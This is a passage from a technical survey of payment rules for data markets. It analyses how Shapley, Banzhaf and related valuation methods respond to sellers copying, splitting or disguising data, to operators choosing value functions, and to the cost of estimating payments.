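If the market doesn't know who owns each dataset, the Banzhaf value leaves the least revenue unpaid of the four rules that remove A's gain from copying. It pays out all the revenue until A copies its data. B's payment then falls by 0.25, and that amount is not paid to anyone. Under leave-one-out, A's copying doesn't reduce B's payment, but only because B was already paid nothing.

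The Robust Shapley value gives less weight to small coalitions, so it also cuts C's income by a sixth, even though nobody else has similar data. Someone who mainly wants to reward distinctive data therefore has reason to prefer the similarity discount or the Banzhaf value.

### Should honest duplicates earn less?

Even the Shapley value pays A and B each half as much as C. The question is whether honest sellers with duplicate data should each receive less than an equal share of their data's combined worth.

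The case for paying less is that the second dataset adds nothing for the buyer. Suppose the data that A and B both hold costs 0.3 to collect. Under the Shapley value, B would earn 0.5 by collecting it even if A already had it, so B would spend 0.3 on data that the market doesn't need. Under the similarity discount, B would earn only 0.25, less than the cost of collection, and would do better to collect something else.

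Han and colleagues give an example in which redundancy arises without manipulation. They placed 20 possible facilities and 50 customers at random on a map and valued each facility by how close it was to customers. One site far from the other facilities ranked higher under the Banzhaf value than under the Shapley value, and a site with several close neighbours ranked lower. They suggest the same theory could help to choose more diverse features for a model.

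On the other side, B has done nothing wrong and may have spent as much as A. Calling B's data the redundant one is also arbitrary, because A's adds nothing once B's is in the pool. With neither dataset, the buyer would lose 1. A second supplier also protects the buyer if the first one leaves.

The argument about incentives is also weaker for existing data than for data sellers haven't collected yet. In Agarwal and colleagues' market, shops already record their foot traffic for other reasons and can't improve the records. Paying such a shop less can't get it to collect better data, but might lead it not to sell.

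It seems reasonable to pay somewhat less for duplicates if sellers can still choose what to collect. But this doesn't justify paying ten honest sellers 2% of the revenue between them. The payment is that low only as a precaution against copying. If the market can verify who owns the data, it can decide separately how much to pay for duplicates.

### Who keeps the remainder

Agarwal and colleagues don't say what happens to the money that their discount leaves unpaid, which can be most of the revenue. In their illustration with two identical sellers and a stronger discount ($\lambda=1$), each seller receives 18% of the revenue and 63% goes unpaid. After seller A adds a copy of its data, 86% goes unpaid.

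The simplest arrangement is for the market's operator to keep the unpaid revenue, but the operator would then profit from duplicates. Suppose only A and C sell data at first. The operator collects 2 and pays it all out. If B joins with the same data as A, the buyer still pays 2, but under the similarity discount the operator keeps 0.50. If A then adds a copy, the operator keeps 0.75. The operator would have little reason to investigate the copy, and some reason to recruit more sellers like B or to choose a similarity score that makes datasets look more alike. It could also upload duplicates itself, since it holds everyone's data.

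Returning the remainder to sellers can make copying profitable again. If the operator divided it equally among accounts, adding a copy would raise A's total from 0.42 to 0.54. If the operator instead rescaled the discounted payments in proportion, adding a copy would lower A's total from 0.33 to 0.27. Without C in the market, however, the copy would raise A's share under this rescaling from 1/2 to 2/3.

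Refunding part of the price to the buyer would undermine the pricing formula that gives buyers a reason to bid their true value for accuracy. If the buyer knows that a fraction $r$ of the price will be refunded, the best bid is $1/(1-r)$ times the true value. A buyer who expects a quarter of the price back would therefore overstate that value by a third.

The operator could instead give the remainder to someone outside the market, such as a charity, and cover its own costs with a fixed commission. This would remove its direct interest in duplicates. But sellers would still have a reason to merge, to recover the money. Under the similarity discount, A and B together receive 0.50 if they sell through separate accounts, but would receive 1 if they shared an account. With the Banzhaf value, two sellers gain nothing by merging, although three with identical data could raise their joint payment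 from 0.75 to 1.

A merger of exact duplicates does not harm the buyer, but sellers whose data only partly overlaps might make an agreement that does. In the example of the three shops, suppose the similarity is 0.8 between A and B and 0.2 between C and each of them. Under the discount, A receives 2,000 dollars and B 1,500. If B left the market, A would receive 4,788 dollars, so A could pay B 2,000 to leave and both would be better off, but the logistics firm would lose a percentage point of accuracy. Under the Shapley value, A and B would have no reason to make this agreement, because they earn 7,000 dollars together and A would earn only 5,500 without B.

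### Equal revenue, unequal payments

How much sellers of honest duplicates earn also depends on which datasets the market uses. Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026) point out in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, a short paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, that different choices of data can produce the same maximum revenue but very different payments. If several sellers offer equally valuable data and the buyer needs only one dataset, the market can use one seller's data and pay the others nothing.

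In the example with A, B and C, a market could train on only A's and C's data and still collect 2. Shapley payments would then give A and C 1 each and B nothing. The market could just as well leave out A instead, use both A's and B's data, or alternate between them for different buyers. A payment rule that treats identical accounts equally doesn't protect B if the market never uses B's data.

Joseph and colleagues propose a minimum payment for each seller. The market maximises revenue by choosing which datasets to use for each buyer, subject to seller $j$ receiving at least $\tau_j$. With minimums of 0.4 each for A and B, for instance, the market couldn't always use A's data and ignore B's. Sellers can have different minimums because their costs differ and buyers value their data differently.

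This problem is NP-hard even if all buyers are of the same type and all sellers have the same minimum, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. When data has diminishing returns, Joseph and colleagues give a faster method that meets both goals approximately. It guarantees each seller at least $\tau_j/\eta$ and the market at least $1/\eta$ of the best possible revenue, where $\eta$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers. They leave complementary data and the amount of revenue lost to the minimums for later work.

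They also argue that underpaid sellers invest less in preparing their data, which eventually harms buyers and the market. That is plausible, but their only source for it is a news article.

Minimum payments would also have to be set per owner rather than per account. If A adds a copy and each account is entitled to 0.4, the three identical accounts are owed 1.2 in total, but their data earns only 1. Joseph and colleagues don't consider copying, and they leave open how to stop sellers from exaggerating the minimum they need.

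## What sellers can gain by splitting, disguising or misreporting data

Even if a payment rule removes the gain from exact copies, sellers may still be able to raise their pay by dividing a dataset among several accounts, altering their copies, or misreporting what they hold.

### Splitting complementary data

Suppose a buyer needs data from both seller A and seller B, so the two datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart. The Shapley value pays each seller 1/2. If A divides its dataset into two parts, both necessary, and submits them under separate accounts, the three accounts contribute equally and receive 1/3 each. A's total rises to 2/3.

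Burnat and Davidson extend this to $n$ sellers who are all necessary. A seller who splits into $k$ accounts raises their share from $1/n$ to $k/(n+k-1)$, which multiplies their payment by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

If only the last account to join earns anything, splitting data between two accounts multiplies the payment to one of ten sellers by 1.82, and splitting it among five multiplies it by 3.57. The seller gains because having more accounts makes it more likely to own the last one to join. A seller with $k$ accounts gets exactly the same share by copying its data when all sellers hold identical data. Only the first account to join earns anything in that case, and having more accounts also makes a seller more likely to own that one.

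Not every division of complementary data pays. If the owner of the English half of a translation corpus divides it by sentence, each part is still useful with the matching French sentences, and the seller's total stays at 5 out of 10. But sellers can make the parts necessary on purpose. In a market for columns of figures, A could add a large random number to each figure, submit the results under one account and submit the random numbers under another. Neither column reveals much alone, but a linear regression can subtract one from the other. (The similarity discount would catch this particular trick, because the two columns are nearly identical.)

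Burnat and Davidson prove that if every submitted account is paid its Shapley value, sellers can sometimes gain by opening more accounts. This holds even if more data never lowers a coalition's value and every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. The theorem covers only the Shapley value applied to accounts. But its proof, the example of A and B, relies on only two properties, equal payment for equal contributions and full payout, so sellers can gain in the same way under any other rule with both properties.

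The limit on total payments for identical data also applies when every dataset is necessary. If a rule treats equal accounts equally and makes splitting unprofitable, each further necessary account must at least halve the payment per account. Ten honest sellers who each hold a necessary part could then receive at most 2% of the revenue in total. One can defend low payments for identical data because most of it is redundant, but here the buyer needs every dataset.

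### Rules that stop copying can reward splitting

When A and B are both necessary and A splits its data into parts that don't resemble each other, A's total payment is:

| Rule | 1 account | 2 accounts | 3 accounts | 4 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Similarity discount | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
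| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The Robust Shapley value gives no protection here, because it lowers the weight only on small coalitions and necessary data earns only in the largest one. Leave-one-out pays a copier nothing, but it pays the full value once for each necessary part. Under the Banzhaf value, as Burnat and Davidson point out, A gains nothing by using two accounts and loses by using more. But if the market scales up the Banzhaf payments to distribute all the revenue, A receives the same amounts as under the Shapley value.

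Protecting against copying conflicts with protecting against splitting. Under a semivalue where every other account is present with probability $t$, making one copy multiplies a seller's payment by $2(1-t)$, which is profitable when $t$ is below 1/2. Splitting necessary data in two multiplies the payment by $2t$, which is profitable when $t$ is above 1/2.

For a semivalue that averages over several values of $t$, preventing both gains in the two-seller market requires

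$$2\,\mathbb E[(1-t)^2]\le\mathbb E[1-t]\quad\text{and}\quad 2\,\mathbb E[t^2]\le\mathbb E[t].$$

Adding these and rearranging gives $\mathbb E[(2t-1)^2]\le 0$, so $t$ must always be 1/2. The Banzhaf value is therefore the only semivalue that prevents gains from both a single copy and a two-way split.

Even the Banzhaf value can reward a seller for splitting into three accounts. If a buyer wants any two of three different datasets and pays 1 for each, a seller who owns all three receives 2 in Banzhaf payments with a single account but a total of 2.25 with one account per dataset. So no semivalue removes both the gain from copying and the gain from every pure split.

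In Burnat and Davidson's simulated market, a seller paid by the Shapley value earned 1.37 times its honest payment by splitting its data across two accounts, 1.60 times with three and 1.78 times with four. They consider these results a qualitative match for their formula, which predicts 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 for eight sellers who are all necessary. The formula describes a more extreme case, however, because the simulated sellers had broadly similar data. With three accounts, the seller earned only 0.93 times its honest payment under the Banzhaf value. A flat fee per example left the payment unchanged, though such a fee rewards duplicates.

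For columns of figures, Falconer and colleagues' interventional method also resists pure splits. With squared error and exact regression weights, a seller's total payment is proportional to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f_A,y),$$

where $f_A$ is the part of the forecast that comes from all of A's columns and $y$ is the target. Dividing the columns among accounts, or hiding them behind random numbers, doesn't change $f_A$ as long as the regression recovers the same forecast. The method's other problems remain, including negative prices for useful data and its failure when sellers hold identical columns.

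### Account fees and an earlier proposal

As with copying, each extra account brings in less than the one before, so any fixed cost per account eventually stops a seller from splitting further. When all $n$ sellers are necessary, moving from $k$ accounts to $k+1$ raises the splitter's share of revenue under the Shapley value by

$$\frac{n-1}{(n+k-1)(n+k)}.$$

With two sellers, seller A's second account adds 1/6 of the revenue to A's share, the third adds 1/12 and the fourth adds 1/20. If each extra account costs 6% of the revenue, A stops at three.

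Preventing even the first split would require a much larger fee. With ten necessary sellers, the fee would be 8.2% of the revenue, and honest sellers, who earn 10% each, would have to pay it too.

Game theorists studied false identities before data markets became a research topic. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) adapted the core, the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by leaving. The adapted version resists manipulation by anonymous players, but a solution is guaranteed to exist only if its conditions are relaxed. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) then proposed a rule that always gives a solution, follows from a few simple axioms and avoids the very heavy computation the core requires.

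According to Han and colleagues, this rule protects against players who divide their skills among several identities, but it assumes that each skill is unique. That assumption may suit a team in which every member does a different job. In a data market, however, a seller can give the same data to any number of accounts, so the rule addresses splitting but not copying.

The faithful rule pays each seller the sum of the Shapley values of their individual examples, so splitting a dataset across accounts doesn't change the seller's total. If A's dataset consists of two necessary units and B's of one, A receives 2/3 even with a single account. Burnat and Davidson's theorem doesn't apply because the rule doesn't pay that account its own Shapley value, which is 1/2. But A can still gain by cutting its data into smaller necessary units, if the market accepts them as units.

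### Disguised copies

A seller who expects the market to delete exact copies can alter them slightly. Han and colleagues' limit of $(k+1)\epsilon$ on the extra income from such copies rests on two assumptions about the seller's $k+1$ altered versions:

- Each version adds as much as the original would to any coalition of other sellers.
- Each version adds at most $\epsilon$ to a coalition that already contains another version.

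The proof of the limit separates coalitions that already contain another version of the data from those that don't. In coalitions without another version, an altered copy earns the same as an exact one. In coalitions with one, an altered copy adds at most $\epsilon$, whereas an exact copy would add nothing, and the weights on these coalitions add up to at most one for each account.

The Shapley value allows a tighter bound of $k\epsilon$, because in every joining order the first version to arrive earns what an exact copy would, and only the other $k$ versions can earn the extra $\epsilon$.

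Suppose shop A's altered copy improves the forecast by at most 0.1 percentage points when another version is already in the pool. At 1,000 dollars a point, $\epsilon$ is 100 dollars. Under the Banzhaf value, one exact copy would leave A's payment at 3,750 dollars, and an altered copy can raise it by at most 200 dollars. The bound grows with the number of copies, so a seller who can make many slightly useful versions may still profit.

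The assumptions fail when the altered versions are useful only together. If A uses random numbers to disguise its figures across two columns, the second column adds almost nothing without the first but can add the whole value with it, so $\epsilon$ is no longer small. When A and B are both necessary, an exact copy would reduce A's Shapley payment from 1/2 to 1/3, but the two disguised columns raise it to 2/3.

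If the market groups similar items before paying, the seller's altered items also have to escape detection. Burnat and Davidson prove that if each of $r$ altered items escapes with probability at most $\delta$, and no item that escapes can add more than $B$ to any coalition's value, the expected total payment for those that escape is at most $\delta rB$. With 100 altered items, a 1% chance of escape and a maximum contribution of 50 dollars, this bound is 50 dollars.

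They do not determine how much a rational seller would alter the copies. Larger changes make detection less likely but can cost more and make the data less useful. Their experiments use a fixed list of attacks, so a seller who searched for the best attack might gain more than the results show.

### Sabotaging the valuation

In federated learning, sellers train a shared model while each keeps its own data. To compute Shapley values, the market must ask them to retrain the model on many subsets, and it can't easily check what data they use.

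Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, show how a party can exploit this. The attacker cheats only during the retraining, after the market has trained the full model honestly. Suppose the market treats each batch of data as a player and pays each party the sum of its batches' Shapley values. The attacker then gains by raising the measured value of subsets in which it owns a larger fraction of the batches than it does overall, and by lowering the measured value of subsets in which it owns a smaller fraction.

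Suppose seller A has two batches of data and seller B has one, and each batch adds 2 to any coalition, so A should receive 4 and B should receive 2. When the market tests one of A's batches alone, A secretly uses both. When it tests one of A's batches together with B's, A corrupts its data so that the model is worthless.

| Batches tested | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| One of A's | 2 | 4 |
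| B's | 2 | 2 |
| Both of A's | 4 | 4 |
| One of A's and B's | 4 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

A's Shapley payment rises to 6 and B's falls to zero, although the buyer gets exactly the same model.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks: predicting apartment rents, finding likely customers for a bank and predicting diabetes. Three parties shared 11 or 12 batches in each task, and one party, chosen at random in each of 90 runs, cheated. The attacker's value rose by:

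| Rule | Rents | Bank customers | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the honest values were close to zero. Beta Shapley did well here, but with a different setting from the one in Burnat and Davidson's tests. Zheng and colleagues warn that other versions of the attack might work against it. The attack can also harm buyers if the market uses the values to select data. When the market kept only the two highest-valued batches in the rent task, the model's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.5% under the Shapley value.

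Truth-Shapley, a proposed remedy, first treats each party's whole dataset as one player and computes an ordinary Shapley value. It then divides each party's payment among that party's batches with a second Shapley calculation. In the example, A could still distort how its payment of 4 is divided between its two batches, but could not change the total.

The first calculation uses each party's dataset only as a whole, and a better result for any coalition that includes the party can only raise its payment. So honest participation is the party's best strategy if it believes its real data gives the best results it can achieve. Zheng and colleagues prove that every linear rule with budget balance must have this form to be truthful in their sense. The assumption about beliefs excludes parties who want to damage the final model, a case Zheng and colleagues leave for later work.

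This remedy conflicts with the faithful rule. The overvaluation attack exploits the way that rule adds up payments. Truth-Shapley avoids the attack by going back to one player per account, which makes pure splits profitable again. A market that holds the data doesn't face this choice, because it can do the retraining itself.

### Checking one seller against another

A seller can also invent data. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) designs a market that makes this unprofitable for one simple task. Buyers want to know the mean of a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$. Sellers can take readings at a known cost per reading, and a broker tells them how many to take.

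The broker asks the cheapest seller for all the readings but one and the second-cheapest seller for the last. It then pays each of the two a fixed amount minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$d_i(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2)^2,\qquad d_i=\frac{c_iN_i^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the averages of the two submissions, $c_i$ is seller $i$'s cost per reading and $N_i$ is the number of readings the broker requested. The fixed amount covers the seller's costs, the expected penalty and a share of the profit. A seller who submits the wrong number of readings forfeits the fixed amount.

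Suppose a seller takes only $n$ readings and makes up the rest without changing the average. This saves $c_i(N_i-n)$ but makes the average less accurate, which raises the expected penalty. The net loss is

$$\frac{c_i(N_i-n)^2}{n}.$$

If the broker requests 100 readings that cost a dollar each to take, a seller who takes only 50 and lists each one twice saves 50 dollars but expects to pay 100 dollars more in penalties. The rule therefore deters sellers from copying readings within an account, and no one has to look for duplicates.

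Chen and colleagues prove that each seller does best by being honest if the other seller is honest. They also prove that no rule can make collecting data a seller's best strategy regardless of what the others do, because the broker cannot tell real readings from invented ones if nobody else collects any. Their design keeps the cost of checking to the unavoidable minimum, which is small and equals the difference between the two sellers' costs per reading.

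However, the payments could be very erratic. If the first seller's 100 readings are checked against a single one, the expected penalty is 10,100 dollars, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. The seller would spend 100 dollars on the work and, not counting any share of the profit, would owe the broker money almost a third of the time. Chen and colleagues allow negative payments and note that dividing the readings evenly among sellers with equal costs would reduce the variation.

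The design also depends on the two sellers being different people. Someone who controlled both accounts could invent two datasets with the same average, avoid the penalty and collect more than 10,000 dollars at the buyers' expense. Chen and colleagues expect similar methods to work for more complex models, with more readings from the second seller, but they haven't proved this. They also leave extending the results to sellers who can lie about their costs for future work.

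### Whether it pays to collect new data

The results on copying and splitting mostly treat the data as fixed, so they don't prove what sellers would choose to collect. Chen and colleagues do include the cost of collection, but only for the one task they study. For other markets, the effects on what sellers collect have to be inferred from the payments.

A natural benchmark is to pay sellers the leave-one-out value of their data, which is what it adds to everyone else's. Sellers then collect data exactly when it is worth more than it costs, given what the others supply. With diminishing returns, the Shapley value pays at least this much, so it can encourage sellers to collect data that the market already has. Copying may discourage other sellers from collecting data. If recording foot traffic cost shop B 2,700 dollars, B would take part for the Shapley payment of 3,000 dollars it receives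 when everyone is honest, but not for the 2,417 dollars it receives after A adds a copy. Without B's data, the logistics firm would lose a percentage point of accuracy.

When data sets are complementary, the Shapley value can pay a seller less than the data cost to produce. Suppose the English half of a translation corpus costs 6 to produce and the French half costs 2, and the halves are worth 10 together and nothing separately. The corpus is worth more than it costs, but the Shapley value pays only 5 for each half, so nobody produces the English one. Leave-one-out would pay 10 for each half, or 20 in total, when there is only 10 to divide. Covering costs first and then sharing the profit, as in Chen and colleagues' design, would solve the problem, but whoever runs the market would have to know the costs.

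Rules that make splitting unprofitable can pay sellers less than their data costs to collect. If a project needs ten datasets that each cost 1% of the revenue to collect, the Shapley value pays each seller 10%, while the Banzhaf value, which makes splitting unprofitable, pays each only 0.2%. The sellers would then lose money by taking part, even though the data is worth ten times what it costs. Every rule that treats equal accounts equally and makes splitting unprofitable has the same problem, because it can pay the ten sellers at most 2% in total. A market for such projects would need to verify sellers' identities or agree on payments with them before they collect the data.

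## Whether contributions can be measured well enough to pay on

A market can't train a model for every coalition of sellers, so payments depend on which coalitions it samples and how it values them.

### Sampling joining orders

Agarwal and colleagues estimate an account's Shapley value in four steps:

1. Draw a joining order at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Train one model on the data of the accounts that come before this account, and another on the same data plus this account's.
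3. Record how much better the second model is.
4. Repeat this $K$ times and average the results.

Suppose there are $M$ accounts and every contribution lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem is that all the estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$K>\frac{M\log(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

This is many more orders than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives for one account

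$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2K\epsilon^2}.$$

The probability that at least one of the $M$ estimates is off by this much is at most $M$ times as large (the union bound). Setting $2Me^{-2K\epsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ gives

$$K=\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The published proof has $-2\epsilon^2/K$ in the exponent instead of $-2K\epsilon^2$, which would make the estimates less reliable as the sample size $K$ grows. The theorem is still true, but the sample size it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts, when it only needs to grow with the logarithm of that number. For 100 accounts, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires about 1.84 million orders, while the corrected calculation requires about 41,000.

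Even 41,000 orders require a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues draw separate orders for each account, so 100 accounts would need about 8.3 million models. Using the same orders for all accounts halves the number of models, because the model that adds one account's data is also the baseline for the next account. At one second per model, this would still take 48 days on one machine. Shared orders also make the estimates add up to exactly $v(N)$, which separate orders don't guarantee. If an account's data can lower a coalition's value, contributions range from −1 to 1 and the bound requires four times as many orders.

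### Small payments need small errors

With 100 accounts, the average payment is 1% of revenue, so an error of 1% is as large as the average payment. To estimate every payment to within a tenth of the average, the market needs $\epsilon=0.1/M$ and therefore

$$K=50M^2\log(2M/\delta),$$

which is about 4.1 million orders for 100 accounts. Luo, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility*, raise this objection for markets with tens of thousands of data owners. An error of 0.1% of revenue looks small, but it can easily exceed what most of those owners should receive.

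Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so a market can use fewer orders if contributions vary little. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, reduce the variation by estimating the difference between two owners' Shapley values directly, comparing what each owner would add to the same coalition. In the three-shop example, A's data alone is worth 7,000 dollars and B's is worth 6,000. With C's data added, they are worth 9,000 and 8,000. Both comparisons give the correct difference of 1,000 dollars, whereas A's own contribution varies between 2,000 and 7,000 dollars. The method can show which of two sellers should earn more, but not how much either should earn.

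When a buyer values each distinct record separately, as with a list of potential customers, Luo and colleagues compute exact Shapley values without sampling. They work one record at a time and divide its worth equally among the owners who hold it. Their method also covers records that the market assembles from several sources. For example, either of two social networks might be able to identify a customer interested in a car, while only a third firm knows which company makes it. The complete record requires the third firm and one of the networks, so the third firm receives 2/3 of the record's worth and each network receives 1/6. A trained model's accuracy is rarely a sum of separate values for each record, so the method suits markets for lists better than markets for training data.

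### Payments and copying in large markets

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* examines what happens to one owner's payment as the market grows. The owner's data stays the same while others, drawn at random from a common population, join. With $I$ owners in total, the Shapley value is approximately

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{H_{I-1}}{I},\qquad H_{I-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{I-1}.$$

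Here $n_i$ is the number of records owner $i$ has, $\bar n$ is the average number per owner, and $c_i$ measures how much the owner's data differs from the population in ways that affect the model's performance. The formula assumes that a coalition's value depends smoothly on the average of its data points, after a mathematical transformation. Adding a dataset to $k$ others moves that average by an amount roughly proportional to $1/k$, and the Shapley value averages these effects over all coalition sizes. The payment therefore shrinks like $\log I/I$ as the number of owners $I$ grows. Going from 100 owners to 1,000 reduces it to about a seventh.

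Since the payments shrink, the sampling error has to shrink faster. The paper proves that the error becomes negligible relative to the payment if the number of sampled orders grows faster than $I^2/\log^2 I$, and that sampling each coalition size separately also works. In simulations with up to 3,500 owners, both methods' estimates moved closer to the formula, and the whole experiment took less than a minute. But the simulations computed each coalition's value from a simple equation instead of training models.

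The paper doesn't discuss copying, but its formula suggests that copying raises an owner's payment by a larger percentage in large markets than in small ones. The payment is proportional to $n_i$, so an owner with a positive $c_i$ who lists every record twice would earn about twice as much. Opening a second account with the same data would have much the same effect, because one more account hardly changes a large market. In this model, copies give the owner's data more weight in the pool, so they aren't redundant.

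Redundant copies lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a seller's data adds an average of $1/(c+1)$ to a coalition of $c$ other sellers, so that it is worth 1 alone. The weights $p_k(c)$ that Han and colleagues derived for the Shapley value then give:

| Sellers | Payment without copying | Payment with one copy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.293 | 0.404 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.0519 | 0.0839 | 62% |
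| 1,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0130 | 73% |

The increase approaches 100% as the market grows, although its dollar amount shrinks. A fee per account large enough to stop the first copy could be small in dollars, but with 1,000 sellers it would take 73% of an honest seller's payment.

Agarwal and colleagues remark that with many sellers, a fixed number of copies hardly changes the Shapley allocation. This is true of the payment to each account, but a seller who adds copies collects from more accounts. If 1,000 sellers hold identical data and one of them adds a copy under a second account, the payment per account falls only from 0.1000% to 0.0999% of revenue, so that seller's total almost doubles.

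### Nearest-neighbour shortcuts

A market can also value data with a simpler model than the one the buyer receives. KNN-Shapley uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each test case by a vote among the most similar training records. A record's contribution depends only on how the training records rank by similarity to the test case, so the market can compute exact Shapley values by sorting the records, without training a model. For $N$ records, this takes about $N\log N$ steps per test case, plus the work of measuring the similarities.

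Wang and colleagues timed this method for their ZK-Value system. It took 25 to 29 seconds on tables of 10,000 records and about 12 minutes on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A sampling method didn't finish the images within an hour. (The paper's text gives shorter times for KNN-Shapley than its table does.)

Their own version took about three seconds on the same images. It puts records into buckets by a random procedure that usually keeps similar records together. A coalition's value for a test case is the fraction of its records in the test case's bucket that have the correct label. If the bucket holds $m\ge2$ records, $m^+$ of them correct, each record's Shapley value is

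$$\frac{H_m}{m}-\frac{(m^+-1)(H_m-1)}{m(m-1)}\ \text{ if correct,}\qquad -\frac{m^+(H_m-1)}{m(m-1)}\ \text{ if not.}$$

In a bucket with three correct records and one incorrect one, each correct record gets 0.34 and the incorrect one gets −0.27. The four scores add up to 0.75, the fraction of correct labels. The market repeats this with several random sets of buckets and averages the scores.

Wang and colleagues checked the scores by corrupting a tenth of the training records and measuring how often a corrupted record scored below a clean one. They write that the fast version stays within 0.033 of KNN-Shapley on every dataset, for both wrong labels and noisy measurements, but their results support this only for wrong labels. For noisy measurements, the fast version did better by as much as 0.156 on one dataset and worse by 0.076 on another.

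Finding corrupted records is a weak test of a payment rule, because a method can rank all the bad records last and still misestimate how much the good ones are worth to the buyer, especially if the buyer's model works very differently from a nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Choosing the value function

Even with exact calculations, a market has to decide what to calculate. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied how much payments change between value functions that are equally easy to defend. They varied one choice at a time, without changing the model trained on the full dataset:

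- The smallest coalition that counts. A market might treat very small coalitions as worthless, since nobody would train a model on so little data. Diehl and Wilson tried minimum sizes of up to 10% of the dataset.
- The measure of error for numerical predictions, which was either the mean squared error or its square root.
- The cost of false alarms in yes-or-no predictions. They varied the weight on the false-alarm rate between 1 and 1.5 times the weight on the rate of correct detections.

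They tested these choices on three classification tasks and two regression tasks. For each record, they measured the gap between its highest and lowest Shapley payments as a multiple of the average payment. On a credit dataset, changing the minimum coalition size moved the median record's payment by about 5 times the average payment, and some records' payments by up to 15 times. Most records in every dataset were sensitive to the choices. The Banzhaf value gives small coalitions little weight, so its rankings hardly depended on the minimum size. They were about as sensitive as the Shapley rankings to the other two choices.

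Diehl and Wilson looked at single records and at random groups of 10% of the records, so their figures don't show how much a seller's payment for a whole dataset would change. But the choice can matter there too, as the example of the three shops shows. If the market decides that a single shop's records are too few to train on, each shop is worth nothing alone, while the pairs and the full set keep their values. A's Shapley payment falls from 4,000 to 3,500 dollars and C's rises from 3,000 to 3,500, although the logistics firm gets the same forecast.

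This choice can also determine whether copying is profitable. With the original values, A gains 833 dollars from one copy. If a single shop's data is worth nothing on its own, A loses 333 dollars by copying when the copy doesn't count towards the minimum, but still gains 833 dollars when the copy counts as a second shop.

The choice of error measure matters for a similar reason. Suppose either of two sellers can reduce a forecast's typical error from 10 to 6, and both together reduce it to 2. By this measure, each seller adds 4 whether it joins first or second, so copying brings no gain. If squared error is used instead, the first seller to join adds 64 and the second adds 32. Because the second contribution is now smaller, a seller who adds one copy of its data raises its share from 50% to 56%. Both measures rank the forecasts in the same order, so a buyer choosing between models would have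 no reason to prefer either measure.

The operator of the valuation is best placed to exploit this freedom. Diehl and Wilson prove that an operator can find, with little computation, the value function that most favours a chosen group of records. The operator can often rescore the same sampled models for each candidate value function. To set the penalty for false alarms, the operator need only check both ends of its range, because a group's total value changes linearly with that penalty. Sellers would find such favouritism hard to detect, since every candidate value function is defensible.

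A market can reduce this freedom by fixing the value function before anyone submits data. In Agarwal and colleagues' design, the buyer bids a price per unit of accuracy, which leaves less room to change the measure afterwards. But the bid doesn't determine how to train a model on one shop's data, or whether to count such a model at all.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) independently found the same problem in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, which is the closest thing to a reply. They ranked records by value under two common measures of a classifier's performance, accuracy and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The table shows how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

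| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, records that were valuable under one measure tended to be less valuable under the other. The Banzhaf rankings agreed better on every dataset except Pol.

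Tamine and colleagues propose to measure this sensitivity before relying on the values. They plot each record as a point whose coordinates are its values under two basic measures. Any weighted mixture of the two measures corresponds to a direction on the plot, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. If the order changes little as the direction turns, the ranking is robust. A robust ranking is not enough for a market that pays sellers, because the payments can change a lot while the ranking stays the same.

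### Proofs that sellers can check

An operator could also falsify the results. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drug company that pays a group of hospitals a million dollars for patient data. If the operator moves 5% of the payout from a small rural hospital to a large client, nobody else can tell, because privacy rules stop them from seeing the records and repeating the calculation.

ZK-Value addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The sellers and the buyer each publish a commitment, which hides their data but prevents anyone from replacing it later. The operator receives the data, computes the scores by the bucket method and publishes a proof that they follow from the committed data. Each seller sees only their own scores and can check them against the proof.

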